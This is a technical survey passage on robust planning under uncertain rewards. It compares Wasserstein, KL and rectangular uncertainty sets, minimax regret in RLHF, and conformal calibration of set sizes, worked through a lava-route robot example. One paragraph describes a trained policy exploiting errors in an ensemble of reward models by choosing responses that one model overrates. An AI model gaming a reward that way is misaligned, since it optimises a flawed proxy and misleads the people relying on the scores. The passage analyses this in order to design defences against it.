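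The posterior itself does not require pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula by treating reward as evidence that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty in the usual Bayesian way. The result is +β ln E[exp(r/β)], which for normal scores is the mean *plus* variance/(2β). This formula favours responses on which the reward models disagree, so a designer has to justify caution on other grounds.

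### A Wasserstein ball is a norm ball of means

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) puts a Wasserstein ball of radius δ around a learned reward model. It treats the model as a distribution with all its probability on one reward vector, which has one entry for each possible response to a given prompt. The paper proves that the mean rewards of the distributions in the ball are exactly the vectors within distance δ of the learned one.

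The proof takes two steps and works for any starting distribution P, whether or not it is a single point. Let d be the norm of the difference between two reward vectors, and take any plan γ that pairs R from Q with R′ from P. Then

‖E[R] − E[R′]‖ ≤ E_γ‖R − R′‖ ≤ ( E_γ‖R − R′‖^q )^(1/q),

so the mean can't move further than the Wasserstein distance. To show that it can move that far in any direction, add the same vector Δ to every reward in P. The mean moves by Δ, and the cost of the move is exactly ‖Δ‖.

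With an ℓp norm, the worst case is therefore the mean return minus δ times the dual norm of the policy's visits, as for a norm ball. The set also has the same weaknesses as a norm ball, including that it treats the rewards of all responses as equally uncertain unless the designer rescales them.

It also follows that the spread of the posterior doesn't affect the plan. A max-min planner with a Wasserstein ball around a posterior makes the same plan as one with a norm ball around the posterior mean. The table illustrates this with the route example. For the three posteriors compared earlier, which have the same mean, it shows the radius beyond which a robot that commits to one route takes the long one.

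| Posterior for the lava weight | KL radius | Wasserstein radius |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Never switches | 4 |
| Normal | 2 | 4 |
| Power law | 0 | 4 |

A Wasserstein ball can include rewards that the posterior excludes, which is an advantage if the posterior might be wrong about what is possible. A KL ball around a single learned reward is useless because it contains only that reward. But the Wasserstein ball doesn't use the evidence about which weights are uncertain. To get both benefits, a planner could scale the distance d by the posterior covariance, so that a change to a well-known weight counts as a larger distance than the same change to an undetermined one.

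### The plain worst case against regret

Wang and colleagues want to keep the ball but drop the plain worst case. They use minimax regret instead.

Their training method uses the ℓ1 norm. For one prompt, let π_i be the probability of response i and r̂_i its learned reward. The plain planner maximizes

Σ π_i r̂_i − δ · max_i π_i.

The opponent subtracts the whole budget δ from the reward of the most probable response, so the planner spreads probability evenly over the top few responses. Suppose four responses have learned rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and δ = 2. The plain planner gives the best two responses a probability of 50% each, while the regret planner gives them 75% and 25%.

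The difference arises because the opponent can always maximize a regret planner's regret by raising the reward of a single response, the one with the highest r̂_i − δπ_i. This response has a high estimated reward, but the policy rarely gives it. The planner therefore spreads some probability over close competitors, giving more to those with higher estimated rewards, and leaves the rest on the response with the highest estimate.

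Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the plain policy's. This condition favors the regret policy. If the ranking were correct, always giving the top-ranked response would be better than either policy, and there would be no need for a ball.

They compared the methods by training a language model with half a billion parameters. A learned reward model supplied the training reward, and a larger held-out reward model, which agreed with it on 85.7% of comparisons, scored the results. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, optimized the learned reward directly. GRPO scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The scores are improvements over the initial model, averaged over five runs, at the point in training where the held-out score was highest.

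| Method | Held-out score | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Plain worst case | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The plain worst case did worse than no protection. The simpler regret method gives its whole bonus to one sampled response, while the full version spreads the bonus over several and enlarges the budget as the model drifts from its starting point. The simpler version scored 1.17, so switching from value to regret accounts for more than half of the gap between the plain worst case and the best result. However, regret alone did not beat GRPO. Tuning also helped, because the researchers chose several of the method's settings using the stronger reward model.

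The shape of the set seems a likelier cause of the plain method's result than excessive pessimism, which is the explanation Wang and colleagues give. An overly cautious policy should stay close to the initial model and gain little training reward, but the plain policy drifted as far as the best regret policy and gained as much. As the budget grows, both planners approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses, and most possible responses of a language model are gibberish. A ball in which every response is equally uncertain does not steer the policy toward responses known to be safe.

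The experiment also doesn't show that regret is the better criterion for avoiding disasters, because it measured average quality and included no hazard like the lava. The regret-minimizing robot crossed the lava when the set was all weights from −6 to 6. If it commits to one route, it also crosses at every other radius, because the long route's worst-case regret is always higher than the short route's.

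### Balls around the preference data

The researchers who put a ball around preference data are mostly worried that the people who use a model will differ from those who supplied its training data. They train the model to have the lowest loss under the worst data distribution in the ball:

min over θ of ( max over P in the ball of E_P[loss(θ)] ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the answer a person actually chose. With a KL ball, the opponent can only make existing comparisons count for more or less. With a Wasserstein ball, it can also alter the comparisons themselves, at a cost that depends on the size of the change.

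Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss guards against confident wrong predictions, which is different from guarding against low rewards. Suppose 100 people say whether they would cross one lava cell to save four steps, and 80 say yes. Under the comparison model with its confidence parameter at 1, the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + exp(−(4 + w))), where w is the lava weight, and the best-fitting weight is −2.6. If an opponent can change the share of yes answers by up to 10 percentage points, the model with the lowest worst-case loss predicts 70%, which gives a weight of −3.2. If the opponent can change the share by up to 30 points, the best prediction is 50% and the weight is −4.

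The fitted weight never drops below −4, however large the ball is, because a model that predicts 50% has the same loss whatever people answer. If only 20 of the 100 people had said yes, the ordinary fit would be −5.4, and enlarging the ball would raise it toward −4. The robot would take the long route with ordinary training, but with a ball of 30 points the routes would tie, and the robot would no longer have a reason to avoid the lava. Robustness to changes in the data makes the model's predictions less confident, which makes the robot more cautious only if uncertainty leads to safe behaviour.

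*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies KL and Wasserstein balls to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The KL version weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ means a stronger opponent. This is exponential tilting again, but toward high losses instead of low returns. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes under small changes to the input.

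A comparison may have a high loss because it reflects a minority's preferences or because someone labelled it wrongly. The KL version gives it extra weight in either case, so it risks amplifying labelling errors.

For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while the rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2). Going by these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with the robust versions and 4 times as much with the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

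In one experiment, a small model was trained on simulated preferences that put 90% of the weight on text expressing fear and 10% on anger, and the test preferences were then moved toward anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training preferences but got much worse as they shifted. Both robust versions stayed stable and did better under the shift, as intended.

They also tested Llama models on a public leaderboard of general tasks. With 3 billion parameters, the instruction-following score was 0.55 with ordinary DPO, 0.62 with the Wasserstein version and 0.74 with the KL version. With 8 billion parameters, the KL version raised the mathematics score from 0.03 with ordinary DPO to as much as 0.24, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. The 1-billion-parameter model scored higher than 0.03 in mathematics with ordinary DPO, so part of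 the improvement may come from avoiding damage that ordinary DPO did to the larger model.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the lava survey above, 10 percentage points were a total variation distance of 0.1. The authors first train a robust reward model. Next they train the language model against an opponent that can change the mix of prompts but not the reward model, so this stage offers no protection against errors in the reward.

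The reward models were trained on 400,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

| Radius | Average accuracy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% |

The best average is only 0.6 points above that of ordinary training, which is about the size of the standard errors. The gain on reasoning is clearer, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5% at the same radius. At a radius of 1, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst comparison in each training batch, and the resulting model does no better than guessing, much as one would expect from the lava survey.

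When Mandal and colleagues applied the same ball to DPO, much larger radii worked. Accuracy on one set of unfamiliar comparisons peaked at a radius of 0.4, rising from 61.1% to 64.4%. On another set, it peaked at 0.8, rising from 69.2% to 70.6%. A radius of 0.4 had ruined the reward models, so a radius that works for one training method can be far too large for another, even with the same data and distance measure.

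## One worst case for the whole plan or one for each state

Once a planner has a set of candidate rewards, it still has to decide how the opponent may use it. The opponent can pick one reward and apply it to the whole plan, or pick a different one at each state. Let x(s) be the expected number of visits to state s. The two worst cases are

whole plan: min over w of Σ_s x(s) (w·φ(s)),

state by state: Σ_s x(s) (min over w of w·φ(s)).

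A plan's worst-case value is never higher with a worst case for each state than with one for the whole plan, because the opponent can choose the same candidate at every state. The two values are equal when a single candidate is the worst at every state the plan visits. This holds in the route example, where only the lava weight is uncertain, and would still hold if the short route crossed five lava cells. The difference matters when a plan involves several uncertain things at once.

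### Rectangular sets and extensions

A set of rewards is rectangular if the rewards at each state can vary independently of those at other states. Combining one candidate's rewards at some states with another candidate's rewards at the remaining states then gives a candidate that is also in the set. Researchers call such a set s-rectangular, or sa-rectangular if the rewards of different actions in the same state can also vary independently. Separate intervals for each reward and ℓ∞ balls are rectangular. Ellipsoids, ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls and lists of posterior samples are generally not.

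Suppose the evidence shows that one of two terrains has weight −4 and the other has weight 0, but not which. The candidates for the pair of weights are then (−4, 0) and (0, −4). A plan that crosses both terrains earns −4 under either candidate, but its state-by-state worst case is −8, because each terrain is given its own worst weight. This equals the ordinary worst case over a larger set that also contains (0, 0) and (−4, −4). The larger set is called the rectangular extension of the first, meaning the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Taking the convex hull never changes a plan's worst case, but the rectangular extension can, because it adds new corners. Here the −8 comes from the corner (−4, −4), which the evidence rules out.

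Gadot and colleagues prove the general version. The standard method for planning state by state is to repeat the robust Bellman update,

v(s) ← max over π_s of min over R of Σ_a π(a|s) ( R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ),

where v(s) is the current estimate of the worst-case return from s. The minimum at s involves only the rewards at s, so it makes no difference which rewards at other states go with them. The original set and its extension allow the same rewards at s, so every update is identical and both converge to the same values. A planner that runs this method on a non-rectangular set therefore solves the problem for the extension, and nothing in the output warns the designer.

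### A route across n unfamiliar terrains

Suppose a route crosses n unfamiliar terrains, one cell of each, and their weights are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The designer wants to guard against weights up to two standard deviations from the mean. The joint set is a ball of radius 4,

w₁² + … + w_n² ≤ 16.

The lowest total in this ball is −4√n, reached when every weight is −4/√n. But each weight on its own can reach −4, so the rectangular extension is a box in which every weight ranges from −4 to 4. The lowest total in the box is −4n.

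| Terrains n | Joint penalty 4√n | State-by-state penalty 4n | Probability of a total below −4n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 8 | 0.23% |
| 9 | 12 | 36 | 1 in a billion |

A robot that plans with the joint set would walk up to 12 extra steps to avoid nine such terrains, while one that plans state by state would walk up to 36. The total has a 2.3% chance of falling below the joint worst case for every n.

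Planning state by state also doesn't lower the penalty for a route that spreads its risk across terrains. A route through four cells of one unfamiliar terrain and a route through one cell each of four different terrains both have a penalty of 16. With the joint set, the mixed route's penalty is 8, because the four terrains are unlikely to all be bad.

The state-by-state result depends on how the designer divides the task into steps. If crossing all nine terrains counts as one step, the opponent must choose all nine weights together, and the penalty drops from 36 to 12.

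### The comparison in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both rules on posterior samples before they ran the Lavaland experiment. One robot chose the trajectory whose total reward was highest under its worst sample. The other added up the lowest sampled reward at each time step. They combined this choice of rule with different zero points in the two simple conditions. The choice of rule had a larger effect than anything else they varied, and minimizing per time step was "substantially more robust".

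They hypothesize that this reflects the approximate inference, which gives the robot only a limited sample from the posterior. When the robot minimizes per time step, the worst case for each terrain type can come from a different sample. When it minimizes over the whole trajectory, a single sample has to capture the worst case for every terrain type.

Suppose there are 30 independent samples and three unfamiliar terrains, and a sampled weight counts as bad if it is below −2. There is a 98% chance that every terrain has a bad weight in at least one sample, but only an 11% chance that some sample has bad weights for all three. Minimizing per step can take each terrain's weight from a different sample, so it in effect builds up to 30³ = 27,000 combined rewards.

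The per-step rule's advantage therefore comes partly from poor sampling, and a sample that covered the posterior better should have reduced it. Some advantage would remain, because the per-step rule is also more cautious when the set is exact. With 30 samples and nine terrains, the expected penalties are 12.3 for the whole-plan rule and 36.8 for the per-step rule, close to those in the table. The whole-plan rule would need about 700 million samples for an even chance of reaching a penalty of 36.

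The comparison doesn't show whether the result came from better coverage or extra caution. A rerun with many more samples would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report one. If they judged robustness by how often the robot touched lava, as in the main experiment, the measure itself also gave a more cautious rule an advantage.

### What rectangularity buys

The main benefit of a rectangular set is that the planner can use dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one state at a time. The robust Bellman update converges to the true worst-case values, and its error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each round. If the rewards of different actions are also independent, the opponent's best choice is the lowest reward for every state and action, whatever the policy. The planner can then put those rewards into its model and solve an ordinary Markov decision process, with no need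 to randomize.

A second benefit of rectangularity is a policy that is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example where this fails without rectangularity. The opponent picks a number t between 0 and 1, and only the first step counts. In state A, the best action earns 1 − t. In state B, the planner can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and earn 2t − 1.

If the planner is sure to start in B, the opponent sets t to 0, and the planner should play safe. If the planner is equally likely to start in either state, it should gamble in B half the time, which guarantees an expected return of 1/4, while always playing safe guarantees 0. The gamble is a hedge because its return is high exactly when A's is low. So the right action in B depends on whether the planner might have started in A.

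For the same reason, a robot with a non-rectangular set may abandon its plan halfway. Suppose it has to cross one unfamiliar terrain, and can then either cross a second or take a detour of three steps. With the joint ball, the worst case is −5.7 for crossing both terrains and −7 for crossing the first and then taking the detour, so it plans to cross both. After the first terrain it plans again, counting only the rest of the route. The second terrain now has a worst case of −4 and the detour has a reward of −3, so it takes the detour, although it has learned nothing new. It can avoid this by keeping to the original plan, or by still counting the first terrain when it computes the worst case.

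A robot that plans state by state compares −8 with −7 at the start, chooses the detour, and sticks to it. Sticking to a plan in this way is called dynamic consistency. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites earlier research that connects this property to rectangular sets of beliefs.

The drawback of taking the worst case separately in each state is that the planner guards against combinations of rewards that no single candidate contains. If the candidates are linear in the features, there may be no weight vector that produces the state-by-state worst case.

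### Why reward uncertainty stays tractable without it

Researchers adopted rectangularity mostly for uncertain transition probabilities, where it is hard to do without. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), planning with a polyhedral set of transitions takes polynomial time if the set is rectangular and is NP-hard otherwise. The paper also notes that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that a Bellman-type equation typically fails to hold without rectangularity.

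Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle than uncertain transitions because a policy's return is linear in the rewards, a property Grand-Clément calls "amazing". The return is generally not linear in the transition probabilities, since changing one changes how often the planner reaches every later state.

Because of this linearity, the planner can optimize over visits while keeping the whole-plan worst case. If the set is a finite list or a polytope, the linear programs from the first section solve the problem exactly. If the set is closed and bounded and the planner does not observe its rewards, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

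This advantage disappears when transitions are uncertain too. Grand-Clément's method for that case again assumes a rectangular set. Even for a rectangular polytope, finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard if rewards can depend on the next state.

### Planning with non-rectangular reward sets

Gadot and colleagues use a single norm ball around the whole reward function, while Derman and colleagues use a separate ball at each state. With a single ball, the usual dynamic programming can't find the best policy, because changing the action in one state changes how often the policy visits other states, and therefore the worst-case reward there. Gadot and colleagues therefore improve the policy in small steps along the gradient of its worst-case return. They prove that the gap from the best possible worst-case return shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

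In a comparison of the two kinds of set on a small problem, the test rewards came from a normal distribution with correlations between states, which neither planner had access to. One planner used an ℓ2 ball of radius α at every state, and the other used one ℓ2 ball of radius α for the whole reward function. Over 1,000 test rewards, the single ball gave a better average return in the worst 5% of cases, and its results depended less on α.

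At the same radius α, the rectangular set is larger than the single ball, because with S states it reaches a distance of α√S from the estimate rather than α. Gadot and colleagues repeated the test over a range of radii, which makes the comparison fairer than a test at one radius. They acknowledge that the single ball needs a larger radius than the rectangular set to cover all the rewards that might be true.

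They then tried larger simulated control tasks, in which the agent received a penalty inside a certain range of positions. When the range in testing was far from the one in training, their method did better than both ordinary training and training on varied rewards. This is evidence for robust planning in general, but not for choosing the single ball instead of a rectangular set, because the experiments didn't include a rectangular planner.

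### Treating each prompt separately

Language-model training involves the same choice, with prompts as states and responses as actions. Taking the minimum of an ensemble separately for each response is planning with the rectangular extension of the list of reward models, since the worst case can use one model's score for one response and another model's score for the next. Hahami and colleagues also compute a separate worst case for each prompt-response pair.

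Wang and colleagues apply their Wasserstein limit to each prompt separately, which makes the set rectangular across prompts. They prove that the opponent's best overall strategy combines its best choices for the individual prompts. The best policy also splits by prompt if the model can choose its responses to each prompt freely. Real language models only approximate this, because the same parameters determine the responses to all prompts.

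*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses a single worst case shared by all prompts. Its reward is linear in a set of features, and the worst case is taken over one confidence set for the weights, so the same weights apply to every prompt.

The two rules can give very different scores. Suppose five reward models have independent normal errors on each of 1,000 prompts. For a fixed policy, taking the minimum on each prompt lowers the average score by 1.16 standard deviations. Using the model with the lowest average lowers it by only about 0.04, because each model's errors mostly cancel across prompts.

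But a policy trained against the models can learn to exploit their errors, and then the errors no longer cancel. Suppose every prompt has a bad response that one of the five models scores at 10 and the other four correctly score at −1, and each model makes this error on a fifth of the prompts. An honest response scores 0 under all five. A policy that always gives the bad response averages 1.2 under every model, so it beats an honest policy when the minimum is taken over the whole plan. When the minimum is taken on each prompt, the bad response scores −1 and correctly loses to the honest one.

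The true reward here is in the rectangular extension but not in the original set or its convex hull. As with the posterior samples in Lavaland, the state-by-state rule makes up for a set that is too small. If the set included a sixth model that scored all the bad responses at −1, a planner using the whole-plan minimum would reject them too.

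## Choosing the size of the set and testing its coverage

In every construction, the designer must choose one number, such as a probability level, a sample count, a tolerance or a radius, and this choice can change the plan. In the route example with the normal posterior, the robot crosses the lava if it guards against all but the worst 5% of lava weights, but takes the detour if it guards against all but the worst 2%.

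| Way of choosing the size | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability level | A posterior | A return above the worst case with the stated posterior probability |
| Sample count from a tolerated failure probability | Independent posterior draws | A limit on the posterior probability of a return below the worst case |
| Calibration on held-out cases | Past cases with known answers that resemble the new one | A stated coverage over new cases, even if the posterior is wrong |
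| Sweep over many sizes | Enough computation to plan repeatedly | Nothing, but it shows what each increase in caution costs |

Choosing the set's size by a probability level or by the scenario theorem's sample count relies on the planner's own beliefs to estimate the chance of failure. Calibration uses a record of past errors instead.

### Plotting the cost of caution

In a sweep, the designer plans with sets of many sizes and plots each plan's worst-case return against its average return, as Brown and colleagues did by varying λ in BROIL. In the route example, the guaranteed return falls from −4 to −8 as the radius grows from 0 to 4, while the average return stays at −4. Just above 4, the average drops to −8, and neither return changes as the radius grows further. The designer then only has to decide whether a lava weight below −4 is plausible enough to justify four extra steps on every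 trip, which doesn't require an exact radius.

Some designers may find it easier to name an acceptable return than a probability. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, let them specify the return instead. In terms of rewards, a plan's fragility is the smallest number k such that, under every reward, the plan falls short of the target return by at most k times that reward's distance from the estimate. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest fragility. With an estimated lava weight of 0 and a target of −7, a robot that may randomize takes the short route on a quarter of trips. If lava is harmless, the robot meets the target exactly. Otherwise, it falls short by a quarter of a point for each point by which lava is worse.

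Zhao and colleagues prove that each target corresponds to a radius when only the objective is uncertain and some convexity conditions hold. In the route example, every target between −8 and −4 corresponds to a radius of 4, where all mixtures of the two routes have the same worst case. They also derive the "price of reliability", the rate at which the guarantee falls as coverage rises, which equals the fragility divided by the density of the errors at the edge of the set. For the short route with the normal posterior, one more percentage point of coverage lowers the guarantee by 0.11 near 90% and by 0.29 near 97%. Above 97.7%, the robot takes the long route, and more coverage doesn't lower the guarantee any further.

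### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the radius from the errors that an estimator made on cases it had not seen. Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, use it to build sets for worst-case planning. The cheaper of the two versions they describe has four steps:

1. Split the past cases into two groups and fit the estimator on the first.
2. For each of the n cases in the second group, compute a score that measures how far the truth was from the estimate.
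3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the tolerated failure rate.
4. For a new case, include everything whose score is no larger than that.

Suppose a company has already run robots at nine sites, each with a terrain that the designer had forgotten. The planner estimated the forgotten weight beforehand, and people later worked out the true one. The errors, true weight minus estimate, were

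−3.4, −2.1, −1.2, −0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2.

If the score is the size of the error, the sorted scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 2.8, 3.4 and 5.2. For 80% coverage, k is 8 and the radius is 3.4. The estimate for lava is 0, so the lowest weight in the set is −3.4 and the robot takes the short route. For 90% coverage, k is 9, the radius is 5.2, and the robot takes the long route.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case is drawn in the same way as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/10. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores can tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the estimator, though a bad estimator gives a larger set.

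With nine calibration cases, 95% coverage would require the tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so the set has to include every weight. A finite radius requires at least 19 cases for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration groups, so coverage with any one group can be lower. With nine cases and a nominal coverage of 90%, there is a 13% chance that the set covers fewer than 80% of new cases.

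The choice of score matters as much as the level. The largest error in the list, 5.2, came from a terrain that was better than expected, so it doesn't give the robot a reason to avoid lava. If the score is instead how far the true weight falls below the estimate, the ninth smallest score is 3.4, and the robot takes the short route at 90% coverage with the same nine cases. The designer has to choose the score before seeing the errors, because comparing the resulting sets and picking the score that gives the preferred one would break the coverage guarantee. Zhao and colleagues offer a selection procedure that preserves the guarantee.

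For several weights at once, Johnstone and Cox measure the error relative to an estimated covariance matrix, which gives an ellipsoid like the credible region. Past errors determine its radius, whereas the credible region uses a chi-squared quantile. If a planner's standard deviations are all half as large as they should be, the scores are twice as large, and calibration doubles the radius to compensate.

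### Calibrating on decisions

The company in the example eventually learned the true weights. Usually nobody ever does, but people's decisions may be on record. In *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, Lin, Delage and Chan (2024) use those decisions to calibrate the set.

The method splits the decisions into two groups and estimates the weights from one of them. For each decision in the other group, it considers the weights that would make that decision optimal, finds the ones closest to the estimate, and records the angle between them and the estimate. The appropriate quantile of these angles becomes the size of the set. At a level of 95%, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing some weights under which the next person's decision is optimal.

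That is a weaker guarantee than coverage of the true reward. Suppose 19 people each choose between the robot's two routes, and 2 of them take the long one. The estimated lava weight is 0, and each score is a distance from that estimate instead of an angle. The people who take the short route get a score of 0, and the two who take the long route get a score of 4, because −4 is the weight nearest to 0 that explains their choice. At 95%, the radius is the 19th smallest score, which is 4. The set therefore stops at −4, where the routes tie, and the robot crosses the lava even if the two cautious people think a lava cell is as bad as 50 steps. Decisions on maps with longer detours would reveal more about how bad people think lava is.

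Lin and colleagues bound the average loss of the resulting plans when the set covers practically every decision. One term in the bound measures how far apart two weight vectors can be and still explain the same decision. Another, σ, is the distance between the true weights and the average of what people believe. Neither shrinks with more decisions.

In simulations with 1,000 decision-makers who each misjudged the weights differently, planning with the calibrated set instead of the estimate alone reduced the true loss by 20–30% on a shortest-path problem and 40–57% on a knapsack problem. Coverage was above the nominal level with 50 calibration decisions and close to it with 100 or 200. With only 160 decisions for both steps, the set gave no benefit. Performance improved quickly as the coverage level rose to 50%, then levelled off or got slightly worse, so the level that gave the best returns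 was well below the conventional 95%.

### Sets shaped by the decision

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that when a cautious planner knows only a set's coverage, no rule guarantees more than max-min across all the distributions consistent with that coverage. They also prove that a planner who wants the highest average guarantee, subject to a limit on how often returns fall below the guarantee, can achieve it by first building a suitable set and then applying max-min.

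The best set for this purpose often has a cut-off that varies from map to map, unlike a ball or any other region with a fixed cut-off. Suppose that on half of all maps the detour takes 8 steps, as before, and on the other half it takes 44. The robot may fall below its guarantee on 2% of trips. If it leaves out the worst 2% of lava weights on every map, it takes the 8-step detour where it can, with a guarantee of −8, and crosses the lava on the other maps, with a guarantee of −8.1. The detour's return is certain, so the robot falls below its guarantee on only 1% of all trips. It can therefore accept a 4% failure rate on the maps where it crosses, which raises the guarantee there to −7.5 and brings the overall rate to 2%. Kiyani and colleagues derive the best way to divide the allowed failure rate between cases and give an algorithm that works from a finite sample. In experiments on medical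 diagnosis and recommendations, the algorithm gave higher utility than other conformal methods at the same risk level.

In the same example, the stated failure rate is 2% over all trips, but the rate on trips across lava is 4%. If only one map in ten had the long detour, the best division would allow failures on 20% of the crossings. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, object that a risky action can look acceptable because safe actions elsewhere bring down the average. They require the stated rate to hold separately for each action, so the robot would have to keep failures to 2% of the trips on which it crosses lava.

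This is harder to calibrate, because the sets determine which action the planner takes and so which cases fall in each action's group. Zhu and colleagues address this by setting a separate threshold for each action. Their theory covers a finite list of actions, so it suits choosing between treatments better than choosing among all of a robot's policies. On two real datasets, their method came much closer than earlier ones to the promised rate for each action, with similar utility.

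### Whether past cases resemble the new one

All of these guarantees require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. This can be a reasonable approximation for a medical classifier with thousands of past patients, but it is doubtful for one designer's reward in a new environment.

It isn't clear which past cases could be used to test coverage. The designer's earlier projects had different goals, and other designers may not make the same mistakes. Held-out comparisons from the same people are easy to collect, but they only test whether the planner predicts comparisons in familiar environments. If none of those environments contained lava, good coverage on them doesn't show whether the set covers the right lava weight. A robot may need a worst-case plan because the new environment is unlike the familiar ones.

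Suppose errors had a standard deviation of 2 in past cases but have a standard deviation of 4 in the new environment. A set whose lower limit on the weight was calibrated for 95% coverage then covers only about 79% of new cases. More generally, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of past and new cases, so a distance of 0.2 could reduce it from 95% to 75%. Past cases alone are not enough to estimate this distance.

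Planning can also make the calibration data less representative. Wang and colleagues point out that optimizing a language model changes its responses, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. A set calibrated on the initial model's responses may not cover the trained model's responses.

Calibration is most credible when an organization, such as a company with hundreds of comparable sites, sets many similar tasks and later learns how they turned out. The nine sites in the lava example are useful because the designer forgot to list a terrain at each one. If the designer had listed every terrain, the errors would have been smaller and the resulting radius would have been too small to be safe.

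### How researchers have chosen r, β and the Wasserstein budget

Recent methods for uncertain rewards mostly choose the size of the set in other ways. To choose r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a policy at each of several values. They computed each policy's worst-case return under the r it was trained with and kept the value that gave the best return.

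This rule favours small sets. If a policy's average proxy reward is above the reference policy's, its worst case improves as r rises. A policy below the reference policy on the proxy has a negative worst case, so it can never be the max-min policy. The best achievable worst case therefore cannot fall as r increases, and an exact planner following the rule would always choose the largest r available, which means relying on the proxy as much as the options allow.

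The researchers ended up with smaller values of r in four of their five environments because training did not find the max-min policies. In Traffic, the policy trained at r = 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330 on the r = 0.9 set, while the policy trained at 0.3 had a worst case of −22 on the same set. The rule in effect selected the value at which training failed least. In Glucose, it selected the largest value tested, 0.9, although training at 0.8 gave a better true return (−33,300 against −48,200).

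Comparing all the policies at the same r is fairer but doesn't settle which r to train with. In Tomato, the researchers compared four training values this way. Training at 0.1 gave the best worst case when they evaluated at 0.1 or 0.4, and training at 0.4 gave the best at 0.7 or 0.9. The true returns differed far more, at 0.13 for the policy trained at 0.1 and 8.24 for the one trained at 0.4. The reference policy's true return was 5.96.

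Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose r. They recommend starting with a moderate value and suggest estimating r. If people can label the true reward for some of the state-action pairs the reference policy visits, the designer can compute the sample correlation and a confidence interval, then use the lower end of the interval as r when planning. With 50 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75. With 500 pairs, it runs from 0.54 to 0.65. This would base r on evidence about the reward, though only in states the reference policy visits.

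Hahami and colleagues tie their variance penalty to β, the setting that limits how far a language model drifts from its starting point. Developers adjust β for other reasons, which changes the penalty even when they have learned nothing new about the reward. For example, if the ensemble's variance for a response is 0.25, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 so that the model can learn faster raises the penalty on that response from 0.6 to 2.5.

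A fixed multiplier also requires an accurate variance estimate. If the members' spread is half the true uncertainty, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely tuned multiplier works partly because it compensates for such errors. They recommend training reward models on how confident people are in each comparison, because the usual labels are the same whether a preference is held with 51% or 99% confidence.

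Wang and colleagues let the size of their Wasserstein ball grow during training. Their formula for the budget is a base value plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the current and initial models. To set the base value, they propose scoring a small batch of the initial model's responses with both the learned reward model and a stronger one, and measuring the disagreement. The justification for the rest is an inequality. If h is the size of the learned reward's error on a response, then for any λ > 0

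average h under the current model ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL + ln E₀[exp(λh)] ),

where E₀ is the average over the initial model's responses. More drift therefore allows more error, which is a good reason for the budget to grow. But the last term depends on the largest errors, including those on responses that the initial model almost never gives. The best policy reached a KL of about 32. That is enough drift for a model to put all its probability on responses that the initial model would give about once in 100 trillion tries, and no pilot batch would contain one of those.

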